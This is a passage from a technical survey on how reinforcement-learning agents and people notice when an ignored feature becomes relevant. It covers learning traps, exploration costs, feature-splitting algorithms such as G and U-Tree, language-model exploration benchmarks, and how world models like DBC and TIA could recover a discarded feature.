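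These worlds are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings. They cite earlier work in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or previous actions instead of the state of the game. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, lists five studies that report evidence of policy confounding.

A large buffer protects against policy confounding because old data remain correct when the rules stay the same, but after a relevance change it can have the opposite effect. In the three-button machine, the old presses with a reward of 0 keep the average low for thousands of rounds. A smaller buffer would discard them sooner, but it would also contain fewer examples of anything outside the agent's current habit.

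### Learning traps in people

Psychologists have studied the same loop between attention and choice in people. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) defines a learning trap as a false belief that persists even with extensive experience. It uses computer simulations and experiments to study a trap caused by selective attention. In the experimental task, people see cartoon bees and choose whether to approach each one. Approaching a friendly bee earns points, and approaching a dangerous one loses them. Avoiding a bee doesn't affect the score, but it gives no information.

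In an experiment where two features together determined which bees were dangerous, only about 20% of participants learned the full rule, while about 45% settled on a rule that used just one of the features. The simpler rule made them avoid some friendly bees, so they never received the feedback that would have corrected it. Several interventions that were expected to help did not prevent this. People are less likely to get stuck on the simpler rule if they also see the outcomes of options they did not choose.

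In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) adapted the task for young children. Participants decided whether to put each of 16 blocks on a machine. Each block had either stripes or spots, in black or white, and one of the four combinations was bad, for example white stripes. Participants started with four stars or stickers, gained one for each good block they put on the machine, and lost two for each bad one.

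Ignoring colour makes it look sensible to avoid stripes, just as ignoring the lamp makes it look sensible to avoid the third button. If only white stripes are bad, the half of striped blocks that are black earn 1 and the half that are white lose 2, for an average of −0.5. Someone who attends only to pattern should therefore avoid stripes, and will never find out that black stripes are good.

In the first study, only 10% of 42 adults learned the correct rule, while 69% followed a rule based on pattern or colour alone. Another study compared 64 children with 45 adults on the same task:

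| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average final stickers or stars | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

Children and adults made similar guesses about which blocks were bad, but children were more willing to try them anyway. Both groups of children were more likely than adults to learn the correct rule for these blocks, although they did not reliably apply it to blocks of a new background colour. The youngest children also earned the least. With only 16 blocks, they had little time to profit from what they had learned, and they kept trying blocks they knew were bad.

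Liquin and Gopnik then tested whether children and adults differed because of the evidence they saw or because of how they learned from it. They chose the blocks for 64 children aged four and five and 70 adults. Some participants saw all four combinations, as exploring children usually did, and others saw only three. With all four, 59% of children and 43% of adults learned the correct rule, compared with 16% of children and 6% of adults with three. Age had no significant effect once the evidence was the same, which suggests that adults in the earlier studies had failed mainly because they stopped gathering evidence.

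The rule stayed the same in those studies. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* reports two experiments, with 316 participants between them, in which the relevant features changed during learning. People who received feedback only on what they approached often fell into a trap and were then unlikely to notice the change or learn the new best rule. Of the human studies, this one is the closest to a silent change in a machine.

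### Noticing what one was told to ignore

Attention can also limit what people learn even when the evidence is in front of them. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017), in *Costs of Selective Attention*, tested 34 children aged four and five and 35 adults. Participants saw a red shape and a green shape, one on top of the other, and were told to watch one colour. A moment later they saw another pair and reported whether anything had changed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Notice Information That Adults Miss*, adults noticed 94% of changes to the shape they were watching and children noticed 86%, but children noticed more of the changes to the other shape, 77% compared with 63% for adults.

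The same participants then searched drawings of imaginary creatures for one feature, such as an X on the body. Children later remembered the features they had not searched for with 72% accuracy, and adults with 59%. Neither test changed what the features meant, so the tests measure what people take in but not how they adapt to such a change.

Sloutsky and Nathaniel Blanco later made an initially unimportant detail essential, The Sector reports in *Adults only pay attention to what helps them*. Adults found it hard to readjust because they had not learned the detail, while children recovered quickly.

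But children are not always better at finding a new use for an ignored feature. In *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children*, Schuck, Li and colleagues (2022) asked participants to press one of two buttons depending on which corner of a frame a coloured patch was closest to. The patch's colour was random at first. From the second block of trials, it also indicated the correct button, but nobody told the participants. The old strategy still worked, so no increase in errors drew attention to the colour. Of 47 children aged eight to ten, 27.5% switched to using colour, compared with 28.2% of 39 adults. Unlike with the third button, participants could have found this pattern just by watching the colour.

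Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) studied a related rigidity in planning, in which people simplify a problem and then keep that simplification when another would work better. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of switching to a different representation, as well as the effort of representing more detail.

The percentages from these experiments don't predict how often artificial agents will miss a change, because people bring expectations to a task, understand instructions and learn from a few examples. Sloutsky says adults would do well at noticing the ignored information if told to pay attention to everything, but an encoder that has dropped the lamp cannot restore it through an instruction. In Liquin and Gopnik's last study, better evidence helped many adults because they could still see both features.

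### What exploration costs

An agent can schedule exploration by choosing a random button in a fixed share ε of rounds. Before the change, a random press in the three-button machine earns (0.9 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.33, which is 0.57 less than the usual habit. After the change, the agent loses about 2.05 per round compared with the best policy, and it takes 6/ε rounds on average to find the payoff. If the change comes after T rounds, and one payoff is enough to learn from, the total loss is about

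0.57·ε·T + 12.3/ε

This is smallest when ε is the square root of 21.7/T. The best rate is about 4.7% for a change after 10,000 rounds and about 0.5% for a change after a million. The agent does not know T, so it may explore too much in a stable world or too little in a changing one. The best rate is higher if one payoff is not enough to change the agent's behaviour.

Random presses also waste tests on buttons the agent already knows. The agent needs six random presses on average to find one payoff, and it loses 3.4 in reward along the way. If it tested only the third button, it would need two presses and lose 1.8. A designer can encourage this with a bonus that grows the longer an action goes untested, such as κ√τ, where τ is the number of rounds since the last test and κ is a constant. With κ at 0.03, the bonus exceeds 0.9 after 900 rounds, so the agent presses the third button about once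 every 900 rounds and loses an average of 0.001 in reward per round. It then takes 1,350 rounds on average to find the new payoff.

If the agent keeps a separate count for each combination of lamp colour and button, it can test the third button under both colours every 900 rounds. This doubles the average loss from testing to 0.002 per round but shortens the average delay to about 450 rounds. The difference is greater when the lamp is rarely red. If the lamp is red in 1% of rounds, 100 tests of the third button include only one red round on average, but an agent that ignores the lamp when counting treats the button as thoroughly tested.

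These counts become harder to keep as the number of features grows. With three buttons and 20 two-valued features, there are 120 pairs of a feature value and a button, but more than three million combinations of all 20 feature values and a button. To keep the counts, the agent also needs access to the ignored features, and a bisimulation encoder cannot provide it. A split world model could, but only if the part that chooses test actions can read the distractor branch. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's bonus for poorly predicted states would not encourage tests of the third button, because pressing it does not affect the next state.

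An agent could also periodically compare its ignored features with the rewards in its stored observations. This takes computation but gives up no reward, and it could reveal the lamp's reversal in the two-button machine. It cannot reveal what the third button yields unless the stored observations include presses of that button. Suppose the agent makes 20 test presses every 10,000 rounds. Together they give up 18 units of reward, and after the change about half of them would yield 5 units each, all in red rounds. Any check that included the lamp would clearly show the pattern. But the agent would wait an average of about 5,000 rounds for the next set of tests, and it would miss about 10,000 units of reward in that time.

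Meinert and colleagues want a continually learning agent to use active sensing, which means controlling what information it acquires and how deeply it processes it. Such an agent could look at the lamp more closely from time to time, but it would still have to press the third button to find the new payoff.

Some tests are too dangerous to run. If pressing the third button caused damage worth 100, random presses in 1% of rounds would lower the agent's reward by about 0.33 per round, more than a third of what it normally receives. Suau and colleagues note that safety-critical applications restrict exploration, and they suggest randomising the conditions in a simulator instead. This can break misleading habits, but a simulator built before the change will still give a reward of 0 for the third button unless its designers also vary the reward rule. A Dreamer agent has the same problem with its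 own world model. It can imagine pressing the button thousands of times, but it will predict a reward of 0 each time.

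## How can an agent find out which ignored feature now matters?

A test press can show an agent that its rewards have changed, but not why. The agent still has to pick out the lamp from everything else it could have observed, such as a scratch on the casing or the hum of the motor. It can sort its rounds by each candidate feature in turn and look for one that separates the wins from the losses. Some learners from the 1990s build their whole representation this way, starting with no distinctions and adding one only when it separates situations with different rewards.

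### The G algorithm

Chapman and Kaelbling (1991), in *Input Generalization in Delayed Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the G algorithm for observations made up of bits, features that are either on or off. It works as follows:

1. G treats all observations as one state and estimates the value of each action there.
2. For every bit, it keeps separate statistics for the times the bit was on and the times it was off. These cover both the immediate reward and the estimated value of what follows.
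3. A t-test checks whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.
4. If they do, G splits the state in two by that bit and repeats the process in each half.

G produces a decision tree whose leaves are the agent's states. A bit that never makes a detectable difference never enters the tree. Chapman and Kaelbling compared G with backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. In one domain, G reliably found the optimal policy, while backpropagation failed in every run, although they tried many combinations of settings. They also found that backpropagation may have succeeded in an earlier case because the domain there was linear.

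Under the two-button machine's old rule, G would split by shape, because the left button pays 0.9 on squares and 0.1 on circles, and would leave the lamp out of the tree. After the change, the leaf for squares mixes rounds where the lamp is green and left still pays 0.9 with rounds where it is red and left pays 0.1. Suppose the agent presses left on squares in ten green rounds and ten red rounds, and wins nine of the green rounds and one of the red. An irrelevant feature would separate the wins this cleanly only about once in 900 cases, so G would split the leaf by lamp if it used a test at the usual 5% level. Once G has split the leaf for circles too, the agent can earn 0.9 again.

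Old data can hide this difference. Suppose the leaf also contains 1,000 left presses made on squares before the change, half of them under a red lamp. With the 20 new rounds added, red squares average 0.88 and green squares 0.90, a gap that chance could easily produce. The agent would need about 46 new red rounds, instead of ten, for equally strong evidence. Testing only the rounds since the change is better, but the agent must then estimate when the change happened.

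### U-Tree

McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* describes U-Tree, a 1996 algorithm that selects individual features, as G does, but also keeps the raw history. U-Tree stores each step as an instance, with an action, an observation and a reward, and links the instances in time order. Its tree sorts the instances into leaves, and each leaf holds the agent's estimate of each action's value.

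U-Tree grows a trial layer of branches, called the fringe, below its leaves to divide each leaf's instances by further features. It then compares the future discounted rewards of instances in different fringe branches using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is too large to attribute to chance, the fringe branches become real leaves, and a new fringe grows beneath them. The new leaves inherit the stored instances, so they start with data.

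When rewards are either 0 or 1, the largest gap is the difference in the share of wins, which is 0.8 between green and red squares. The test can also detect differences that don't matter to the agent. If a green lamp meant a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a red lamp meant an even chance of 0 or 1, U-Tree could split by colour even though the average reward is 0.5 for both.

A branch can also test a feature from an earlier step. If the lamp's colour reversed the buttons in the next round, no feature of the current image would explain the losses, but U-Tree could split on the lamp's colour in the previous round. *Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks* presents the algorithm as a way to handle both observations that contain too much and observations that lack something essential.

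McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated highway, where the agent steers between faster and slower trucks but can't control its speed. It can look ahead in three lanes, look back, or move into the lane it is looking at. The reward is -10 for scraping a slow truck, -1 for each step that a fast truck honks from behind, and 0.1 for clear progress. There are more than 2,500 possible observations, and some situations require a memory of three steps. A table covering every sequence of three observations would need over 15 billion states. U-Tree's solution used 143 states and outperformed a policy that an expert spent two hours writing.

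After the relevant features change, a tree may also contain splits that no longer help. *Multi-Modal Utile Distinctions* (Dabney and McGovern, 2010) describes a related learner that uses the same test but can restructure its tree while it runs, which keeps the tree compact.

### How many rounds does it take?

We can calculate how many rounds an agent that stores its raw observations needs to identify the lamp. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate features, each with two values, and exactly one of them now reverses the buttons. Each candidate's score starts at 1. After each round, the agent multiplies the score by 1.8 if the outcome had a probability of 0.9 under the candidate's rule, and by 0.2 if it had a probability of 0.1. Each factor is that probability divided by 0.5, the probability of the outcome if the machine paid at random.

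The lamp's rule fits 90% of rounds, so the logarithm of its score grows by the 0.37 nats per round calculated earlier. An unrelated feature's rule fits only half of them, and its average factor is

½ × 1.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 1

A score that starts at 1 and has an average factor of 1 reaches 100,000 with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, however long the agent waits. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any unrelated feature ever reaches 100,000 is therefore at most 1%. The lamp gets there after about

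ln(1,000 / 0.01) / 0.37 = 11.5 / 0.37 ≈ 31 rounds

The number of rounds varies with a standard deviation of about ten, and the agent needs 20 even if every outcome fits. An agent that could set the features itself might be faster, but it would still need about 18 rounds on average, because one payout never provides more than 0.37 nats of information about its cause.

If the agent has stored what it observed, the rounds that first reveal a change, about 14 in the earlier estimate, count towards the 31 it needs to identify the lamp. Following the old habit loses 0.4 units of reward per round, or about 12 units by the time the agent identifies the lamp. If the agent stored only shapes, buttons and rewards, it must start recording the ignored features after the alarm, so it needs about 45 rounds in total and loses about 18 units.

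The calculation assumes that the agent knows the payout probabilities and which lamp colour would cause the reversal. Allowing either value of each feature to be the cause doubles the number of rules but adds only two rounds. Learning the payout probabilities as well would take longer. The agent also needs a list of candidate features, and a camera image isn't already divided into features such as lamps and scratches. If the agent treated each of the 12,288 colour values in a 64 × 64 image as a candidate bit, it would need about 38 rounds. This works only if the lamp always appears in the same place.

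### False alarms and look-alikes

Testing 1,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level produces about 50 false alarms. Even the result from the ten green and ten red squares isn't strong enough evidence, because one irrelevant feature in 900 would match it, or about one in a group of 1,000. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 1%, each test must use a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Repeating ordinary tests as data arrive raises the risk further, because each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. The scores above avoid this problem because their limit covers all rounds together.

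False splits divide the data, so the agent learns more slowly and has less evidence for finding the next relevant feature. Splitting on an irrelevant feature with two equally common values leaves half the rounds in each new leaf, and five such splits on one path leave about 3%. But if the threshold for splitting is too strict, the agent goes on treating red and green rounds alike. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* claims the first guarantee for this family of tests that holds with a limited amount of data. Its analysis weighs the error from merging states that differ against the error from having too few observations of each. Earlier guarantees assumed that one of the candidate representations was perfect and that the agent would find it given unlimited data.

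The score calculation also assumes that the other features are unrelated to the lamp. Suppose a reflection on the wall matches the lamp's colour in 95% of rounds. Its score would also pass 100,000, after about 41 rounds on average. The agent can tell the two apart only in the few rounds when they differ, so it needs about 52 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the lamp. An agent that chose the reflection by mistake would still average 0.86, but it would fail if someone painted the wall.

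### Features that matter only together

A single-feature test finds the lamp because the agent has already split its rounds by shape. It learned that split, which is half of the new rule, from the old rule. An agent that first meets the machine after the change, and presses at random, has no such split. Neither the shape nor the lamp alone predicts a button's reward, so G would have no basis for splitting on either feature, however much data it gathered.

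U-Tree can find such combinations if its fringe is more than one level deep. A fringe that splits by shape and then by lamp has four groups, in which the left button yields 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. McCallum's stated reason for using a deeper fringe is to discover such joint effects.

The experienced agent would face the same problem if the machine had two lamps and the buttons reversed only when their colours differed. For any one shape and button, the average would be 0.5 for both colours of each lamp, and the agent would see the split between 0.9 and 0.1 only by testing the two lamps together. But this difficulty depends on an exact balance. If the buttons reversed only when both lamps were red, the old button would average 0.9 when the first lamp was green and 0.5 when it was red. The agent could then find one lamp, split the results by its colour, and find the other.

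Testing every combination requires few extra rounds but a lot of computation. These figures use the same 1% error limit as before:

| What the agent tests | Number of tests | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 10 features | 10 | 19 |
| Each of 1,000 features | 1,000 | 31 |
| Every pair of 1,000 features | 499,500 | 48 |
| Every group of three among 1,000 features | 166,167,000 | 64 |

Going from single features to groups of three multiplies the number of tests by more than 166,000 but only doubles the number of rounds, because the rounds grow with the logarithm of the number of tests.

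### Testing whether a feature can be ignored

The opposite approach is to begin with every feature and test which ones the agent can do without. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call a variable policy irrelevant in a state s if one action is best whatever value that variable takes:

there is an action a such that Q\*(s′, a) ≥ Q\*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that matches s in all other variables

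Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Under the machine's old rule, the lamp is policy irrelevant because the left button is best for squares whatever the lamp's colour. After the change, the lamp is relevant because no single button is best under both colours. A lamp that added 0.2 to every reward would be irrelevant by this definition, although G would split on it.

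Learned values are noisy, so two equally good actions can appear to differ. Jong and Stone propose two tests that account for this noise. The first trains the agent 25 times from scratch and checks whether the runs consistently contradict the claim that a single action is best. The second uses the data from one run to build many plausible models of the environment, solves each model, and counts how often the action is best. The second test uses less experience but more computation.

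The main example is a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. The destination does not matter until the passenger is in the taxi. In one case from the first test, the passenger was waiting at the upper left corner, and the destination came out as irrelevant at every taxi location. With the passenger inside, it came out as relevant everywhere except on four squares where driving north was always a good choice. A rule-learning program then generalised from the states the taxi had visited. One of its rules wrongly ignored the taxi's vertical position in the rightmost column. Driving left is usually best there, but not for a passenger who wants to go to the upper right corner.

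Jong and Stone limit the harm from such mistakes by placing each abstraction inside an option, a course of action that can last several steps. The agent ignores the chosen variable while following the option. Each option has a 1% chance of ending at every step, so the agent can escape from a bad one. The agent uses all the variables to choose between options and ordinary actions, and learns to avoid an option in situations where that option works badly. On larger taxi grids with new obstacles, agents with these options learned an optimal policy much faster than agents without them, averaged over 25 trials.

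This design would work well for the two-button machine. Suppose one option presses the button that the shape alone used to determine. After the change, it still earns 0.9 in green rounds but only 0.1 in red ones. The agent can see the lamp when it chooses, so it can learn to keep the option for green rounds and press the other button in red ones. However, the agent must keep estimating values for every combination of variables, including those it usually ignores.

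Testing variables one at a time can also go wrong when two carry the same information. If a second light always copied the lamp, the agent could ignore either light but not both. Jong and Stone therefore test the pair before dropping both. They also show that knowing which variables the best policy needs isn't always enough to learn that policy. In a small example, two states call for the same action but have different values. If the agent merges them, it can't tell which is better to reach, so it takes the larger immediate reward and ends up in the worse state.

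U-Tree has a related weakness because it calculates the value of what follows an action partly from its current tree. A distinction missing from one part of the tree can therefore hide the need for a distinction elsewhere. Jong and Stone point out that, because of this circularity, U-Tree is not guaranteed to find an optimal representation.

### Features missing from the agent's vocabulary

All these tests need a list of candidate features. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) considers an agent whose list lacks the feature that matters. In the paper's medical example, an agent prescribes a drug without knowing about a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The paper assumes that the agent cannot observe a variable until it learns the variable exists, so sorting past patients would not help.

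Their agent learns from an expert who knows the whole problem but gives only brief advice. If the agent has performed badly enough for long enough, the expert names an action that would have been better in the last step. The agent applies this advice to every situation that looks the same. Suppose it presses left on a red square, and the expert recommends right. Later it presses right on a green square, and the expert recommends left. To an agent without the concept of a lamp, this advice about squares is contradictory. The agent asks which variable differed between the two situations, and the expert names the lamp, so two pieces of advice replace about 31 rounds of statistics.

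In Innes and Lascarides's method, the agent can also ask for another variable that affects the reward. It does so when it cannot find any function of its known variables that fits all its past rewards. This works only because they assume that rewards are deterministic and that the rule never changes. In the two-button machine, a correct press sometimes gives a reward of 0 even under the old rule, so the agent would ask for a missing variable when it had merely been unlucky. It would need one of the statistical tests above to decide when to ask.

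After the agent learns about the lamp, its older records still have no lamp colours. Innes and Lascarides have the agent discard its old counts rather than guess the missing colours. The agent uses what it had learned from those counts to set starting assumptions for the larger model. It starts with a 10% probability that the new variable influences any given old one, and leaves its estimates of long-term value unchanged until new data arrive.

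The agent's average shortfall from the best possible return provably falls below the expert's tolerance for errors eventually, provided that every variable affects the best action in at least one situation. The agent was tested on two tasks. In the first, a robot had to fetch coffee without getting wet, and the agent started with one of six variables and one of four actions. In the second, a factory had to shape, paint and join parts, and the agent started with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. The factory task had 774,144 combinations of state and action. The agent learned optimal behaviour in both tasks, and learned it faster than a version that started from scratch after each discovery.

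With a tolerant expert, the robot typically never learned that it could take an umbrella, because it already performed well enough for the expert to stay silent. This reduced its total reward only slightly. But the agent depends on an expert who is always truthful and already knows which feature matters.

### Searching by experiment with language models

Language models can take a list of features as text and choose their own experiments. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tests this in Feature World, where objects have features such as colour and shape. A single feature, such as blue, earns the reward in the simple version, while only a combination, such as a blue cube, earns it in the harder one. The model tries one object at a time and learns whether it earns a reward. It gets as many steps as an optimal strategy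 would need, in the worst case, to find a rewarding object.

In a later revision that included models from 2025, each model played 200 episodes per condition. When a single feature determined the reward, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both sizes of Gemini 2.5 matched the optimal strategy or came very close. ChatGPT-4o did worse as the number of colours grew, but stayed above random choice. When the reward depended on a combination of features, most models did much worse, and ChatGPT-4o was no better than random with more than seven colours. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro remained nearly optimal in all conditions.

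These scores measure whether a model found a rewarding object, not whether it could name the rule. Sawyer and colleagues tested naming in a small 3D version, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro watched video and told a person which objects to try. Gemini made visual errors in 8 of 15 episodes. With those episodes included, it did not identify the rewarding feature significantly better than when the objects were chosen at random. Finding the relevant feature is harder when the model must first extract the features from images, as a world-model agent must.

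The rule in Feature World never changes, but Sawyer and colleagues tested adaptation to new rules in Alchemy, a game in which potions transform stones that vary in size, colour and shape. Hidden rules determine what each potion does and how much each stone is worth. The researchers replaced these rules without warning after ten of 20 trials. In ten repetitions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered their full performance if they wrote a summary after each trial and received some general information about the game. Without these aids, both models' performance collapsed after the change. Even with the aids, a model that has learned one set of rules may fail to learn the next. ChatGPT-4o improved with them during the first ten trials, but after the change it did no better than a strategy that puts random stones in random potions.

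The Wisconsin Card Sorting Task resembles a relevance change more closely. Players match cards by an unstated attribute, which changes without notice after enough correct matches. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that every language model it tested except DeepSeek needed fewer rounds than humans to complete the first set. That set ends before the first change, so the result measures how fast a model finds a relevant attribute but not how fast it abandons one.

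*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests newer models by changing which tools work instead of which features matter. An agent schedules meetings with three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group works at any time. The working group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session, and the agent finds out only when a call fails. The table shows how often each model completed its task after turn 40 in sessions where the working group changed at that point to one that had never worked before. It also shows Ye's accuracy score, which is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group in successive periods after a change.

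| Model | Tasks completed after the change | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 had a high completion rate but low accuracy because it often called several groups in the same turn. This keeps the task going after a change but wastes calls. The advice was to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. It helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek greatly but barely helped the other two models. This advice would work poorly on the two-button machine, where even a correct press fails one time in ten and the right button depends on the shape and the lamp.

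## How can a neural world model recover a discarded feature?

Even after a statistical test has identified the lamp as relevant, a neural world model must change its weights before its policy can respond to the lamp's colour. This requires raw observations that still show the lamp, an encoder that can still learn, and rewards earned under the new rule. If the latent state holds only the shape and any of these is missing, the agent will keep averaging 0.5 per round on the two-button machine.

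### What the agent needs for recovery

An agent could save memory by storing latent states instead of images. If the encoder has dropped the lamp, each stored state depends on the shape alone, z = f(shape). A later network g then outputs g(f(shape)), which is the same for red and green rounds with the same shape, no matter how big g is or how long it trains.

A frozen encoder limits new rounds in the same way. Zhang and colleagues could reuse their frozen walking encoder for standing and running because it already kept the features those tasks needed. On the changed machine, a new policy that uses a frozen shape-only encoder gets an average reward of 0.5 from either button.

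The agent could use memory to get around this limit only if the lamp changed slowly. Suppose the lamp had a 1% chance of switching colour each round. Once the agent had learned the pattern, it could infer the hidden colour from the reward for its last press with 90% reliability, and the colour would probably still be the same. By acting on that inference, the agent would average about 0.81 without ever seeing the lamp.

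Old rewards can hold recovery back even when the images are good. Images from before the change show the lamp clearly, but their rewards follow the old rule. Suppose a replay buffer holds the last 100,000 rounds, and the agent trains equally on all of them and tries both buttons at a steady rate. After n new rounds, a fully trained reward predictor expects these payouts on a red square:

left: 0.9 − 0.8n/100,000

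right: 0.1 + 0.8n/100,000

The second estimate overtakes the first only after 50,000 rounds, by which time the agent has lost about 20,000 units of reward. The agent could avoid most of this loss by discarding the old rewards and keeping the old images for objectives that don't use reward. Those objectives cannot replace new rewards, because methods that suppress uncontrollable distractors also suppress uncontrollable features that matter, as Pendharkar points out.

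The best average pay on the changed machine therefore depends on what the agent can retrain and what data it has:

| What the agent retrains | Data | Best average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward predictor, above a frozen shape-only encoder | New images and rewards | 0.5 |
| Everything after the encoder | Shape-only latent states and new rewards | 0.5 |
| The whole model | Old images and old rewards | 0.5 |
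| The whole model | New images and new rewards | 0.9 |
| Policy and reward predictor, reading both parts of a frozen split model that stores the lamp | New images and new rewards | 0.9 |

The last row shows the advantage of a distractor branch. If the branch encodes the lamp, the agent can recover the feature without retraining its encoder. Stored latent states are then enough, provided they include the outputs of both branches. But they go out of date whenever the encoder changes, while the agent can always encode raw images again.

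### How bisimulation training separates red from green

Training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and the gradient gives the direction and strength of the adjustment. In Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), the reward gap between red and green squares averages 0.82 after the change if the agent keeps its old habit. If their latent states are a distance d apart, the average slope of the squared loss is

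2(d − 0.82)

Near d = 0, the slope of the loss is −1.64, so increasing the distance between the states reduces the loss. The slope becomes less steep as the states separate and reaches zero at d = 0.82.

If the two states are exactly equal, DBC's metric loss usually would not separate them. The loss uses the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, and the slope of an absolute value is undefined at zero, where software usually sets the gradient to zero. Any difference between the states, however small, is enough to restore the full gradient.

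Because DBC uses single rewards, it is unlikely to encode different images of the same shape identically. Even under the old rule, chance differences in reward tend to keep these images about 0.18 apart. This noise makes DBC a less accurate bisimulation metric, but it may leave a small difference between red and green that later training can enlarge.

If the agent presses at random, the metric does not push the model to represent the lamp again, and the model can recover that feature only through the reward predictor and the critic.

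### How the lamp could move between TIA's models

In task informed abstractions (TIA), the reward loss should lead the task model to encode the lamp in its state s⁺. Under the old habit, the adversarial loss should also lead the distractor model to remove the lamp from its state s⁻.

The reward loss only weakly favors storing the lamp. Fu and colleagues use a reward loss equal to half the squared error plus a constant. After the change, half the squared error averages 0.125 for a model that has only the shape and 0.045 for one that also has the lamp, so storing the lamp reduces the reward loss by 0.08. Adding a fair coin flip to s⁺ raises the dynamics error by 0.69. If both losses have a weight of 1, better reward predictions alone don't offset that increase.

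The result depends on the size of the reward, because squared error grows with the square of the reward. With a reward of 3 instead of 1, the squared error would fall by 0.72, just enough to offset the penalty on dynamics error. That penalty would also disappear if s⁺ stayed within the 3 units of dynamics error that Dreamer does not penalise.

Image reconstruction can provide a stronger reason to store the lamp. If the distractor model stops drawing a ten-pixel lamp, the combined image has the wrong colour there, which adds 2.5 to the loss. The task model can remove that error by storing the lamp, which adds only 0.69 to the loss. The lamp may therefore return to s⁺ mainly because one of the models has to draw it.

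For this to happen, the adversarial loss must first remove the lamp from s⁻. Keeping a ten-pixel lamp there lowers reconstruction error by 2.5 and raises dynamics error by 0.69, a net benefit of 1.81. The lamp's value to the adversarial predictor is only 0.08, so the adversarial loss needs a weight above 1.81/0.08, or about 23. The extra loss that makes the distractor model reconstruct the full image raises this threshold.

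The training schedule could make recovery harder. Because early rewards tend to be sparse and noisy, Fu and colleagues suggest starting with a large adversarial weight and slowly increasing the weight on the extra reconstruction loss. If the rule changes late in training, it would therefore change when training pushes the distractor model hardest to keep the lamp. Restarting the schedule after detecting a change might help, although this is an inference from the losses. The lamp could also be missing from both models for a time if the distractor model drops it before the task model stores it.

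### A suppressed input that becomes useful

An experiment with much smaller networks comes closer to testing such a recovery, although it involves no world model. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2023) trained 99 networks to choose between two answers using two inputs, which represented the direction of motion and the colour of a cloud of dots. For the first 800 trials, colour was random and only motion predicted the answer. Then, without any signal of the change, colour predicted it too for another 500 trials.

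Each input x was multiplied by a gate g and a weight w, so it contributed g·w·x to the output. A penalty pushed the gates towards zero, and the colour gate was close to zero when colour became useful. The networks had suppressed colour but still received it as an input.

Multiplying the gate and the weight slows recovery. The gradient for the gate is proportional to the weight, and the gradient for the weight is proportional to the gate, so neither grows much when both are near zero. The penalty, of strength 0.07, also pushes the gate closed. The colour input had an average size of 0.22, so with a prediction error of 1, the weight must exceed 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32, before the gate starts to open.

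Löwe and colleagues added random noise to every update, which let networks learn about colour while the gate still kept it from affecting their answers. They call this "silent knowledge". Of the 99 networks, 46 switched abruptly to using colour, after an average of 175 trials. Their accuracy on the trials with the least reliable motion rose from 66% just before the switch to 86% just after it. The other 53 networks averaged 64% on such trials once colour had become useful.

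Networks with no penalty, or with one based on the square of each gate, did not show the same delays or differences between networks. When Löwe and colleagues kept the original kind of penalty and added a hidden layer of 48 units, 18% of the networks switched abruptly.

These networks learned from correct answers rather than from the rewards of their own actions. Motion also remained a valid cue after colour became useful, whereas the lamp's reversal makes the old strategy fail, which produces larger errors and a stronger push to change. However, the colour of the dots predicted the answer by itself, while the lamp must be combined with the shape.

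TaskSense's attention mask works much like these gates. It scales the brightness of the lamp's part of the image before the image reaches the encoder, so training can brighten that part only if the encoder already responds to it. The more the mask darkens the lamp, the less the encoder learns about it.

### The distractor branch as an alarm

A distractor branch should contain nothing that helps predict reward, so a branch that starts to predict reward could signal that an ignored feature now matters. TIA already trains a reward predictor on its distractor branch, but Fu and colleagues used it only to check the split during training, not to detect a new rule.

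If the agent keeps its old habit, the lamp alone does not help predict reward before the change, but afterwards it improves predictions by the 0.37 nats per round calculated earlier.

If the agent presses at random, it earns 0.5 under either colour, and the gain is zero. To detect the change, the test must compare a predictor that reads the shape and button with one that also reads the lamp:

| Test | Gain per round, old habit | Gain per round, random presses |
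|---|---|---|
| Lamp against no information | 0.37 | 0 |
| Shape, button and lamp against shape and button | 0.37 | 0.37 |

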